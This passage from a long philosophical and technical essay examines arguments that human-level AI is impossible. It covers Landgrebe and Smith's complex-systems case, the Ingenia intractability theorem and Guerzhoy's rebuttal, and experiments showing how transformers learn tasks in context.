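Rapaport also questions whether a machine would have to model the brain. He quotes Edward Fredkin, the computer scientist who may have started the tank story: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport distinguishes simulating an ability (producing the same results by any method) from emulating it (producing them in the same way). For example, two programs can sort a list of names by different procedures. He thinks most AI researchers want only to simulate human abilities, and that a machine would count as generally intelligent if it came anywhere within the human range.

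Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, makes a similar point about hurricanes. It may be impossible to predict exactly where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but a model can still behave as hurricanes generally do. Copying a particular person might require that kind of exact prediction, but building something with human-level intelligence requires at most a model that behaves as people generally do.

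In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply to people who hope to simulate a brain from the laws of physics. They raise a serious practical objection, which is that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information. They add that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system and not predict an open environment. But a living person is also one such history and cannot predict an open environment either. An exact simulation of a person's brain, given suitable senses, ought to cope with the world as well as that person does.

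People can also build a complex system without being able to predict it. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on, and these simple rules produce intricate patterns. Simon argues that such simulations may have all seven properties of a complex system, and that neural networks have several of them. For example, training can reach different solutions depending on where it starts, and attention makes a network treat the same word differently in different contexts. The anonymous reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suggests that Landgrebe and Smith's argument may instead show that, if intelligent machines are complex systems, people could build them but never prove that they are safe.

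### Rough forecasts and human learners

Landgrebe and Smith say in the book that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine that takes over complex tasks from people, and that a self-driving car needs the reliability that mathematical proof provides. This is a much higher standard than their definition of AGI, which requires only roughly human adequacy. Human drivers have accidents, and as Rapaport says, the sensible question is whether a machine has fewer serious ones.

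They also argue that approximate models of complex systems fail because their errors grow exponentially. This is less of a problem for a system that can keep checking its predictions against new data. If a forecast starts with an error of 1% that doubles every day, the error exceeds 100% within a week. If new measurements bring the error back to 1% every morning, it never exceeds 2%. Conversation allows similar correction, because each reply gives new evidence of what the other person meant.

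Measuring again does not help, however, if nobody thought to measure what matters. Landgrebe and Smith imagined a driverless car in San Francisco or the nearby mountains that meets a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs after a ball, or meets a confused pedestrian in dense fog. They thought that training could never cover such combinations. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers around San Francisco, with some help from remote staff, so a car evidently does not need training on every combination. It may be enough to recognise that something is in the way and slow down. This works because stopping is usually safe, but many human decisions have no equally safe default.

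Simon argues that Landgrebe and Smith face a dilemma, because nobody can accurately predict a hurricane or a stock market crash. If coping with such events requires accurate prediction, people do not cope with them, and a machine need not either. If people do cope, rough models are enough, and computer models of hurricanes are among the best people have.

Children face the same difficulty when they learn, since they have no guarantee that the future will resemble the past. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond suitably to a changing world without preparation, and that intelligence consists in doing so. They add that it relies on unconscious practical abilities, for which no training data could exist. But they are materialists, so they accept that a physical system, shaped by evolution and by its own past, can cope with situations it has never met. The lack of a statistical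 guarantee therefore cannot be what prevents a machine from doing the same. They need some other difference between brains and computers. Their 2019 paper suggests one, since they allowed there that something not made of neurons could learn to converse if it had real intentions and evolved under enough pressure.

### Relevance realisation

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), a group of biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists, try to say what that difference is. They contrast small worlds with large ones, a distinction they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, someone has already specified the possible situations and what counts as success. In a large world, clues are scarce and ambiguous, and most problems are ill-defined. For example, "my friend seems upset" is too vague to reason about until it becomes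 a question such as "did my joke about his job hurt him, and should I apologise?" Relevance realisation is the process of picking out what matters, which makes the problem definite enough to reason about.

Jaeger and colleagues hold that every organism, even a bacterium, can find what is relevant to it, and that no algorithm can. They argue that a living thing must constantly rebuild itself from materials in its surroundings or die, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium needs energy to go on existing. A thermostat has a goal only because its designer chose a temperature. On this view, a system to which nothing is good or bad cannot find anything relevant, and an algorithm never faces the problem of working out what is relevant.

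Jaeger and colleagues describe the process as a continual contest between opposing strategies, such as exploring further and exploiting what is already there, and compare it to natural selection. No fact is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. An organism's goals, the actions open to it and the opportunities around it keep reshaping one another. They conclude that nobody can list the possibilities in advance, which they think an algorithm requires. They accept that computers can imitate parts of the process, but deny that the process itself is a computation.

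This account is more specific than Dreyfus's talk of human needs, and it explains well why relevance matters to organisms. It is less convincing as a limit on what machines can do. A defender of computation can first dispute the idea that algorithms are confined to small worlds. A digital photograph is a fixed grid of numbers, but it can show a scene that nobody has ever imagined. Similarly, a language model's tokens come from a fixed list, which limits the form of its input but hardly limits what the input can be about. Mutual dependence is no barrier in itself either. Programs routinely simulate predators and prey whose numbers affect each other, by updating each in turn. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the programmer decided beforehand that there would be predators and prey, whereas life produces new kinds of participant. That answer works better against a hand-written simulation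 than against a network that forms its own categories during training.

The link with survival is also questionable. A doctor judges which symptoms matter to a patient's survival, not her own, and a chess player sees which pieces matter although his survival is not at stake. People can therefore judge what is relevant to goals they have adopted. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that this skill grew out of a life in which things did matter. That is true of every human being, but it does not show that a system trained on human judgements cannot acquire the skill. AI researchers have also treated limited knowledge as part of intelligence from the outset. Rapaport quotes Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with "insufficient knowledge and resources".

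Whether a model understands depends largely on what understanding is. If it is an ability, then an imitation that reliably picks out the right facts is enough. If it requires that something be at stake for the system, current models lack it however well they perform on tests. Jaeger and colleagues do make one claim about performance, that algorithms cannot solve problems their rules do not encode, explicitly or implicitly. The word "implicitly" makes this hard to check, since any problem a trained model solves was arguably implicit in its weights.

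### How the predictions have fared

Landgrebe and Smith made predictions that are easier to check. In 2019 they expected most people to notice quickly that they were talking to a machine, because its answers would be bland and become less coherent as the conversation went on. The best evidence then available supported them, as OpenAI's GPT-2 had answered only 4.1% of questions correctly in a test of general knowledge. In 2021 they wrote that machines could not learn real conversation from recorded data, that machines could not achieve humanlike spontaneity over a longer conversation, and that large general-purpose models would remain narrow and not generalise.

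The prediction that AI would stay narrow has failed, since a single language model can now translate, write software, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject. The prediction about conversation has largely failed for text. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) surveys a dispute over whether language models have passed Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. There would be little to dispute if judges could still identify the machines at once. Landgrebe and Smith required spoken, face-to-face conversation, which is harder than text chat, so whether a machine can pass their full test remains open.

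After ChatGPT appeared, Landgrebe and Smith put more weight on unfamiliar input. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they called the new applications very impressive, but said that performance declines when the training data contain little or nothing like the input. The model then invents things, including journal articles and valleys in Switzerland. This claim about unfamiliar input has held up better. ARC Prize likewise found in 2026 that reasoning models were reliable only in domains well covered by the underlying model's knowledge. But the decline is a matter of degree, and to show that minds cannot be modelled, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify a limit that no training could move.

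By October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith were arguing mainly about measurement. OpenAI had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, after auditing 138 problems that one of its models often failed and finding serious faults in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored about 23% on a newer, harder set that included private code, compared with over 70% on the old one. This is good evidence that the old scores were unreliable, though some of the faults lowered scores, because some tests rejected correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gap is partly due to harder tasks, that models keep improving on tests that resist leaks, and that a bad benchmark does not prove AGI impossible.

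Landgrebe and Smith's new prediction is that models cannot handle sequences of tokens absent from their training, and that tests will show this if developers constantly renew them, protect them from leaks and base them on non-ergodic data. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long prompt is a sequence that no training text contains. A stronger reading is that models cannot handle new kinds of situation, but there is evidence against this too, including GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC's unfamiliar games and the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Faisal mentions. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that games and mathematics follow fixed rules and are not the complex systems they mean. But to make the prediction testable, they would have to say in advance which data count as non-ergodic. Otherwise they could attribute any success to a regularity that nobody had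 noticed.

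## A theorem that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith held that mathematics cannot adequately model a mind, but gave no proof. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof of a different claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that no method could learn to behave like a person from examples of human behaviour in a realistic amount of time. They grant that thinking is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves as people do must exist, but they think the difficulty lies in finding it.

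If they are right, fitting past data cannot produce AGI even if step 2 of the argument is false. The engineer would fail even with data that represented every context.

### Why some problems are intractable

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. It is intractable if every method takes time that eventually outgrows all such powers, as 2ⁿ does. For n = 10, n² is 100 and 2ⁿ is about 1,000, but for n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Faster computers barely help when the time grows as 2ⁿ, because doubling the speed raises the largest manageable n by only one.

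Most claims of intractability depend on an unproved assumption. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including many in scheduling and code-breaking. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it. The theorem depends on a version of this assumption.

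The number of possible situations grows in the same way, since n yes-or-no features give 2ⁿ situations. Anna's remark, "You're early.", has 13 characters, which a computer normally stores as 104 yes-or-no values, and these have about 2 × 10³¹ possible combinations. A machine that wrote a billion responses a second into a table would need about 640 trillion years to write one for each combination. The table would still omit Anna's tone of voice and the people behind the sofa.

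That rules out a table but not learning, because a very short program can cover every one of those strings, for instance by answering "yes" whenever the first value is 1. The theorem is about how hard it is to find a short program that gives the right answers.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she has time for from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The samples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. She is also guaranteed that a suitable program exists. Her program may be at most K symbols long, where K stands for her available memory.

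The standard she has to meet is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that people might show in situation s. Her program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which her program must beat that rate. The margin has to be non-negligible, meaning that it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If there are 1,024 behaviours and 4 of them are human-like in each situation, random choice succeeds 0.39% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a success rate of just over 0.40% would be enough. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of working is also non-negligible.

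Her program faces situations from the same distribution as its training data. The theorem therefore applies even if the world never changes, and concerns a kind of generalisation that is usually easier than generalising to a new distribution.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver can sample from a distribution of strings, each with n yes-or-no values and a label of 0 or 1. The solver also has a promise that one of these is true:

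- **Perfect:** some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label correctly.
- **Chance:** no program of length at most k is right with probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−a)), where a is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver must decide which case it faces. If n is 10,000 and a is ½, the margin in the chance case is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so even the best program does essentially no better than a coin toss. The two cases are very different, but they are hard to tell apart because the solver sees only samples, and failing to find a good program is little evidence that none exists.

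Now suppose somebody had a fast method for Dr Ingenia's problem. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the method on samples to obtain a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat this enough times to allow for the method's failures, and keep the best program.
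5. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case a suitable program exists, so the method will almost certainly find one that beats chance within those attempts. In the chance case no program of that length can beat chance by the required margin. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for Dr Ingenia's problem can exist, and call this the Ingenia theorem.

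They conclude from the theorem that any system developers finish within months or years must fall short of even Dr Ingenia's low standard, and will be wrong in exponentially many situations however much it improves. They call such systems decoys, and say that anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind one ability at a time, because a quick way to build the parts and join them would be a quick way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

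Taken literally, the theorem is hard to reconcile with the performance of language models, which predict a human behaviour: what people write next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random guess at the next token would be right once in 100,000 tries. Language models do far better than that, even on prompts thousands of tokens long. A defender could answer that no finite test can refute the theorem, because it describes what happens as n grows without limit. But then the theorem also doesn't imply that learning fails in situations of the size people actually face.

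### One letter with two meanings

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof fails because D changes its meaning partway through. He points out that D describes what people do in various situations in Dr Ingenia's problem, but in the proof it is whatever distribution a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle uses, provided that a computer can sample from it quickly. Nothing guarantees that a method which learns human behaviour will also work on such a puzzle. If it doesn't, the procedure breaks down at step 2 and there is no contradiction.

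The appendix to the theorem requires a method that works "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work with this requirement. But the proof would then show only that no fast method can learn every pattern that is easy to compute, which computer scientists have known in outline since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

The proof uses no facts about people, so it would apply equally well to other subjects. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The same reasoning would then imply that learning to sort these photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable, although this only requires comparing each image's average brightness with a threshold.

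Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may succeed in trivially simple situations, where n is small. That exception cannot explain success on ImageNet, because a colour photograph 224 pixels square, a common size for image classifiers, takes about 1.2 million yes-or-no values to represent.

Photographs are learnable because they have structure. Almost every possible grid of pixels looks like static, and almost every string as long as Anna's remark is gibberish. Human behaviour has structure too. If the situations are chess positions, for example, people's moves follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy argues that we can therefore exclude many distributions before looking at the data. This also undermines the claim that Dr Ingenia's problem is easier than the real one. Her perfect data make it easier, but she has to cope with any distribution at all, which may make it much harder.

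Guerzhoy compares the error to one about logic puzzles. Finding yes-or-no choices that satisfy a long list of conditions is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists if every condition involves at most two choices. One therefore has to examine a particular puzzle before calling it intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues did not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not shown it is one of the easy ones. He also agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, the claim they set out to attack.

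### What a repair would need

A repaired proof would have to define "human-like". The set B_s is meant to contain what people might do in situation s, but van Rooij and colleagues don't describe mathematically which behaviours belong in it. Guerzhoy argues that without such a description, nobody can prove that human behaviour contains a hard problem.

The theorem's assumptions create another difficulty. If D is one fixed distribution and a suitable program exists, then a fast method also exists, one that ignores the data and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write this method, but a problem is intractable only if no fast method exists, known or unknown. To fix this, the proof would have to cover a family of distributions, such as the behaviour of all possible people, and show that the family is varied enough to include hard cases.

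Guerzhoy considers whether such cases might occur in some part of human behaviour. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, including ciphers. If the data include their working, the learning problem may become much easier. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key and the data leave out the key, no method can learn to predict the result. But another person could not predict it either, so this failure would not show a difference between machines and people. Repairing the argument would require a hard case that people can handle.

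It would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in preferences that every learner needs. Mathematicians have shown in "no free lunch" theorems that no method is better than another on an arbitrary problem. On a particular kind of problem, though, a method with the right bias can do much better than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, so it looked for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy notes that the original proof does not fail because of biases. It covers every method, whatever its bias, because it allows any distribution. Biases become important once the problem is limited to human behaviour, where a method with the right bias might work well even if a blind search would not.

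*The subset parity learning problem* describes a task that shows how much this can matter. Somebody secretly chooses some of the n positions in a string of zeros and ones. The label is "odd" or "even", depending on the number of ones in those positions. Anyone who knows the positions can work out the label at once. But a guess that gets all the positions right except one agrees with the true label on exactly half of all strings. Ordinary training works by small improvements, and here a nearly correct guess does no better than a coin toss. With n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ possible choices to search. Yet a method that assumes a rule of this kind can treat each example as an equation. If the labels contain no mistakes, it can usually solve for the secret positions with little more than 100 examples.

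Most human behaviour, unlike the parity task, can be partly predicted from partial knowledge. The neighbour who had not yet seen the party could still predict that Ben would reply in English and say something about the time. Gradual training needs this kind of partial success. Some situations are closer to the parity task, however, because a single fact, such as the guests behind the sofa, can reverse the meaning of everything else. The theorem does not show how common such situations are.

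### The argument since 2024

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in Computational Brain & Behavior, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless treat the theorem as settled in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, and write that the sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI. They do not answer Guerzhoy's objection or offer a repaired proof. In a footnote to their preprint, they concede that AI systems may predict or imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and deny only that they can do so across domains. This position is much more plausible, but the proof does not support it, because none of its steps distinguishes a broad domain from a narrow one.

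A short theorem in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows what goes wrong when a definition of general intelligence demands success on every distribution. Suppose a system succeeds at three tasks 95%, 90% and 10% of the time. Its average depends on how often each task comes up, and if only the hardest one does, the average is 10%. In general,

lowest average over all mixes of tasks = lowest success rate on any one task

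So the system passes on every mix only if it passes on every task. With a wide enough range of tasks, every person would fail too. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes that a claim about AGI must specify the mix of tasks or limit which mixes count. The same restriction would remove the worst cases that the Ingenia theorem depends on. A worst-case proof can rule out a learner that quickly masters every easily computed pattern, but it can't rule out one suited to the patterns that people produce.

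Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened or the common belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution is wrong. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the belief. His argument counts against the view that producing minds is intractable by any method, but it does not directly apply to learning from data, since evolution had no samples of human behaviour to copy.

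Children are a closer comparison, since they do learn from the behaviour of the people around them. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a computational process already does what a theorem about real human behaviour would rule out. They could reasonably reply that children inherit a bias that engineers lack. But then the question is whether engineers can design a good enough bias or train a network to acquire one, which is an empirical question rather than a matter of mathematical proof.

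## How varied training teaches a model to infer context

Children seem to learn quickly because they start with biases that suit the world. Defenders of large trained systems argue that a network can acquire such biases by training on enough different contexts, so engineers need not design them by hand. If they are right, step 2 of the critics' argument is false.

### General methods and cheap computing

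Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical part of the case in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power had outperformed methods built on human knowledge of a problem. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. Researchers liked to build in what they knew, but computing kept getting cheaper, and search and learning on a larger scale overtook their work.

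Sutton also thought that the contents of minds, such as our ways of thinking about space, objects and other agents, are endlessly complex because the world is. He wanted programmers to stop writing them in and build only "meta-methods" that can discover them. Dreyfus would have agreed that nobody can write down what people know about everyday situations, but he doubted that a general method could find it. The successes of general methods in chess, Go and speech recognition don't settle the disagreement, because people had already defined those tasks. Chess and Go have fixed rules, and speech recognition has a fixed goal.

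In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a reason to think that predicting text could be a general method of this kind. He argued that predicting the next word well enough requires a model of whatever produced the text. Suppose a detective novel breaks off just before the detective names the culprit. A program that uses only statistics on which words tend to follow which can produce a character's name, but to do much better it has to keep track of the clues, motives and alibis.

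Excellent prediction may require more than training delivers. Few words in a detective novel depend on who the culprit is, so a model can get its average error quite low without identifying the culprit. Keller and Eisenmann think a simple objective can lead to complicated means of achieving it. They draw an analogy with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Researchers have to check whether training has had a similar effect in a particular network.

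Many researchers began to take the idea seriously after Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described the language model GPT-3 in 2020. They had trained it only to predict text, but it could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. On one test of predicting words from a long passage, it beat the previous best result by 18 percentage points. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". Nothing in the prompt states that the task is to name nationalities, and "a physicist" would have been just as true.

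### How fixed weights respond to context

A model's weights stay the same while it reads a prompt, so something else must change when the context does. In a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors, attention is what makes this possible. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and an attention layer recomputes each vector from those of the tokens before it:

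1. From every token's vector, the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would help, the key describes what the token has to offer, and the value is the information itself.
2. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and gives each of them a score.
3. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.
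4. It averages the values according to these shares and adds the result to the current token's vector.

In symbols, if token j has score sⱼ and value vⱼ,

new vector = old vector + Σ aⱼ · vⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

Suppose "baseball" scores 3 for "bat" and four other words score 0. Then "baseball" gets 83% of the attention and the others get about 4% each. If "cave" replaces "baseball" in the prompt, the same weights produce a different vector for "bat". Each layer contains many attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. The next layer starts from vectors that already reflect some of the context.

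Earlier language networks read a text in order and compressed everything they had read into a single fixed-length list of numbers. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, such a network would lose details from the first chapters of a novel by the time they mattered. A network with attention can access those chapters directly.

The same machinery can combine the examples in a prompt. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) interfered with the flow of information inside Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, as it worked on five tasks. They found that the lower layers build a representation of each example using the examples before it, and the higher layers then combine these representations into information about the task.

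### Learning from a prompt as inference

Why would predicting text teach a network to do this? Xie and colleagues point out that documents hang together. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model can predict its later sentences better if it has worked out from the earlier ones that it is a biography. Given a prompt made of examples, the model applies the same skill and works out what the examples have in common. Their formula, written here as a sum and with "context" for their word "concept", is

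p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | context, prompt) · p(context | prompt)

The sum runs over all the contexts the model allows for. In other words, the prediction is an average of the predictions that would suit each context, weighted by how probable that context is given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

p(context | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | context) · p(context)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the context before the model has read anything.

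Suppose a prompt contains sums, and the prior probability that they are in base 9 is 0.001, with base 10 as the only alternative. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, so 7+5 comes to one nine and three ones, and people write it as 13. If "7+5=13" has a probability of 99% in base-9 text but appears in base-10 text only as a slip, 1% of the time, then it is 99 times likelier under base 9. After n examples of this kind,

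odds of base 9 = (0.001 / 0.999) · 99ⁿ

| Examples | Odds | Probability of base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 971 | 0.999 |

After one example, the model should still treat the sum as a mistake. After two, it should complete "8+8=" with 17 rather than 16. An example such as "2+3=5" would have changed nothing, because it is equally likely in either base.

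Each example multiplies the odds by the same amount, but the second causes most of the change in probability. So evidence that builds up gradually can produce a sudden switch, with no special mechanism for changing one's mind. The neighbour on Anna's stairs fits this pattern. A surprise party had a low prior, but a dozen people crouching behind a sofa are far more likely if there is one. The neighbour also looked through the door, which the calculation leaves out because it describes how to weigh evidence that has arrived but not where to find more.

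Prompts made of examples also differ from ordinary text, in which "German" is seldom followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model's error still falls to the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more information about the context than is lost in the unnatural transitions between examples. Their proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution perfectly and that a simple random process generates the text in each context.

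Real networks only approximate this ideal. The base-9 calculation gives the same answer whatever order the examples come in, but when Xie and colleagues tested a small transformer, reordering the same four examples could change its accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

### Contexts with a prior of zero

Critics can use the formula to support their own argument. If the prior for base 9 is zero, the odds are 0 · 99ⁿ, which is zero however many examples the prompt contains. So if the prior covers only the contexts in the training data, the model can never infer a new one. This is step 2 in mathematical form. Xie and colleagues' proof does not refute it, because the proof assumes that the prompt's context belongs to the family used in training.

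Their experiment even supports the critics. They generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five contexts and trained small networks on it. The networks learned to infer which of the five a prompt came from, and they did better with more and longer examples. A network without attention also learned to do this, so the ability does not depend on attention. But when prompts came from five contexts not in the training data, a transformer failed. It also failed after training on a single context, and after training on text with every possible transition between tokens but no consistent contexts. The training data had to contain several contexts, each with its own regularities.

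A defender can reply that a prior can come from a general rule rather than a list of known contexts. If a learner that has seen sums in bases 2, 8, 10 and 16 stores them as four separate possibilities, base 9 has a prior of zero. If it has learned how number bases work in general, base 9 has some probability even though no training text used it. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that a model could learn the content and form of contexts separately and then handle new pairings. The dispute over what it means for data to "represent" a context therefore becomes an experimental question of whether a model trained on a finite list of contexts learns only that list or a general rule.

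### How much variety is enough

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran such an experiment. Each of their tasks resembled the house-price formula, with eight inputs and eight hidden weights:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

Raventós and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts containing up to 16 examples of inputs and outputs from one task. The transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. The training prompts came from a fixed collection of tasks, with new inputs and noise each time. The researchers varied the size of the collection and compared the transformer with two ideal strategies.

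The memorising strategy assumes that every task comes from the training collection. It averages the hidden weights of those tasks, counting the ones that fit the prompt more heavily. No strategy has a lower average error on the training tasks, so training ought to favour it. The general strategy is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the hidden weights from the prompt alone, favouring small values. It does slightly worse than the memorising strategy on the training tasks but much better on new ones.

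With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect of training on more prompts from the same tasks changed from making the transformer memorise more to making it better at new tasks. Even with 32,768 tasks, it saw each one in about 3,900 different prompts, so a lack of repetition does not explain the change.

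This is the best experimental answer to the point about zero priors. The training data gave every other task a probability of zero, but the transformer still solved those tasks, though this made its training error slightly higher. It also didn't need examples from every part of the space of tasks. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of hidden weights from 8 to 32, the space grew exponentially, but the threshold rose only about fourfold.

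Like the old tasks, however, each new task was a weighted sum of inputs, with hidden weights drawn from the same bell curve. The transformer learned a rule for a family from some of its members, as someone might learn how number bases work from a few of them. This is more than Dreyfus and his brother expected, since they thought designers would have to build the family into the network. But the experiment didn't test the transformer on another family. Raventós and colleagues add that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them.

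The arrangement of the data also matters. According to Raventós and colleagues, Stephanie Chan and others found in 2022 that in a simplified setting, in-context learning emerged only if the training data included many rare items and items came in bursts. Ordinary text has both properties. For example, a minor character's name may appear often in one chapter and nowhere else. Storing that name in the weights would hardly lower the average error, but learning to look back through the chapter helps with every such name.

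Later work found that the general strategy can be temporary. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on three kinds of artificial task, including the one with hidden weights. With a moderate number of tasks, the transformers first generalised and then, as training went on, switched to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues could predict their outputs almost perfectly, without looking at their weights, by mixing the two strategies:

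prediction = P · memorising + (1 − P) · general

P starts low because the general strategy is simpler, and networks tend to learn simple solutions first. It rises if memorising reduces the training error by enough to make up for its complexity. More tasks make memorising more complex, so the switch to memorising comes later.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence that a model trained on enough variety never loses its ability to generalise. They trained small transformers to continue sequences from random processes, each with its own probabilities of moving between ten states. A network trained on few processes memorised them, while one trained on more generalised for a while and then lost the ability. Above a second threshold in the number of processes, the network seemed to keep generalising indefinitely, apparently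 because it could not reliably store and retrieve the individual processes.

Even the memorising networks identified which familiar process had produced a sequence they had never seen, rather than repeating old sequences. They needed less evidence to do this than the general strategy did. Knowing about surprise parties helps people in the same way. The disadvantage is that a memoriser has to treat a new situation as one of the old ones.

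These experiments qualify Sutton's lesson. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their smaller transformers raised the variety needed for generalisation, and that adding data without adding variety could make generalisation worse. Extra computing power therefore helps most when the range of contexts grows with it. That range has grown greatly in language models, but no one has established how much variety they need to generalise.

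### Familiar words in a new arrangement

The transformers in those experiments were trained from scratch. A language model has already learned what words mean, so it has to set those meanings aside when a prompt uses the words differently. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk across the grid, moving each time to a word directly above, below or beside the last one, and gave the model only the resulting list of words. Any neighbour of the last word counted as a correct continuation.

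The model's accuracy stayed low at first and then climbed quickly. Park and colleagues also averaged the model's vectors for each word at a late layer and plotted them in two dimensions. After enough of the walk, the plot looked like the grid. To measure this, they added up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring words i and j

E reached its minimum shortly before accuracy rose sharply, which they took as a sign that the model had learned the layout and then used it. In another test, they arranged words in a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The model's representations of the two words were still close together in an early layer but were far apart by a late layer.

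They also arranged the days of the week in a ring in the wrong order. The usual order still dominated the model's vectors, and the new one appeared only in weaker directions. But when the prompt was long enough, the model predicted according to the new order. It could follow the new context without erasing the old one, as a system that weighs several contexts at once might be expected to do.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposed a much simpler explanation. Certain pairs of attention heads copy from earlier text, so that if B followed A before, the model predicts B the next time A appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had already studied such heads as a mechanism of in-context learning. Every step of the walk leads to a neighbour, so a model that repeats earlier steps will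 always predict a valid next step, even if it has no representation of the grid.

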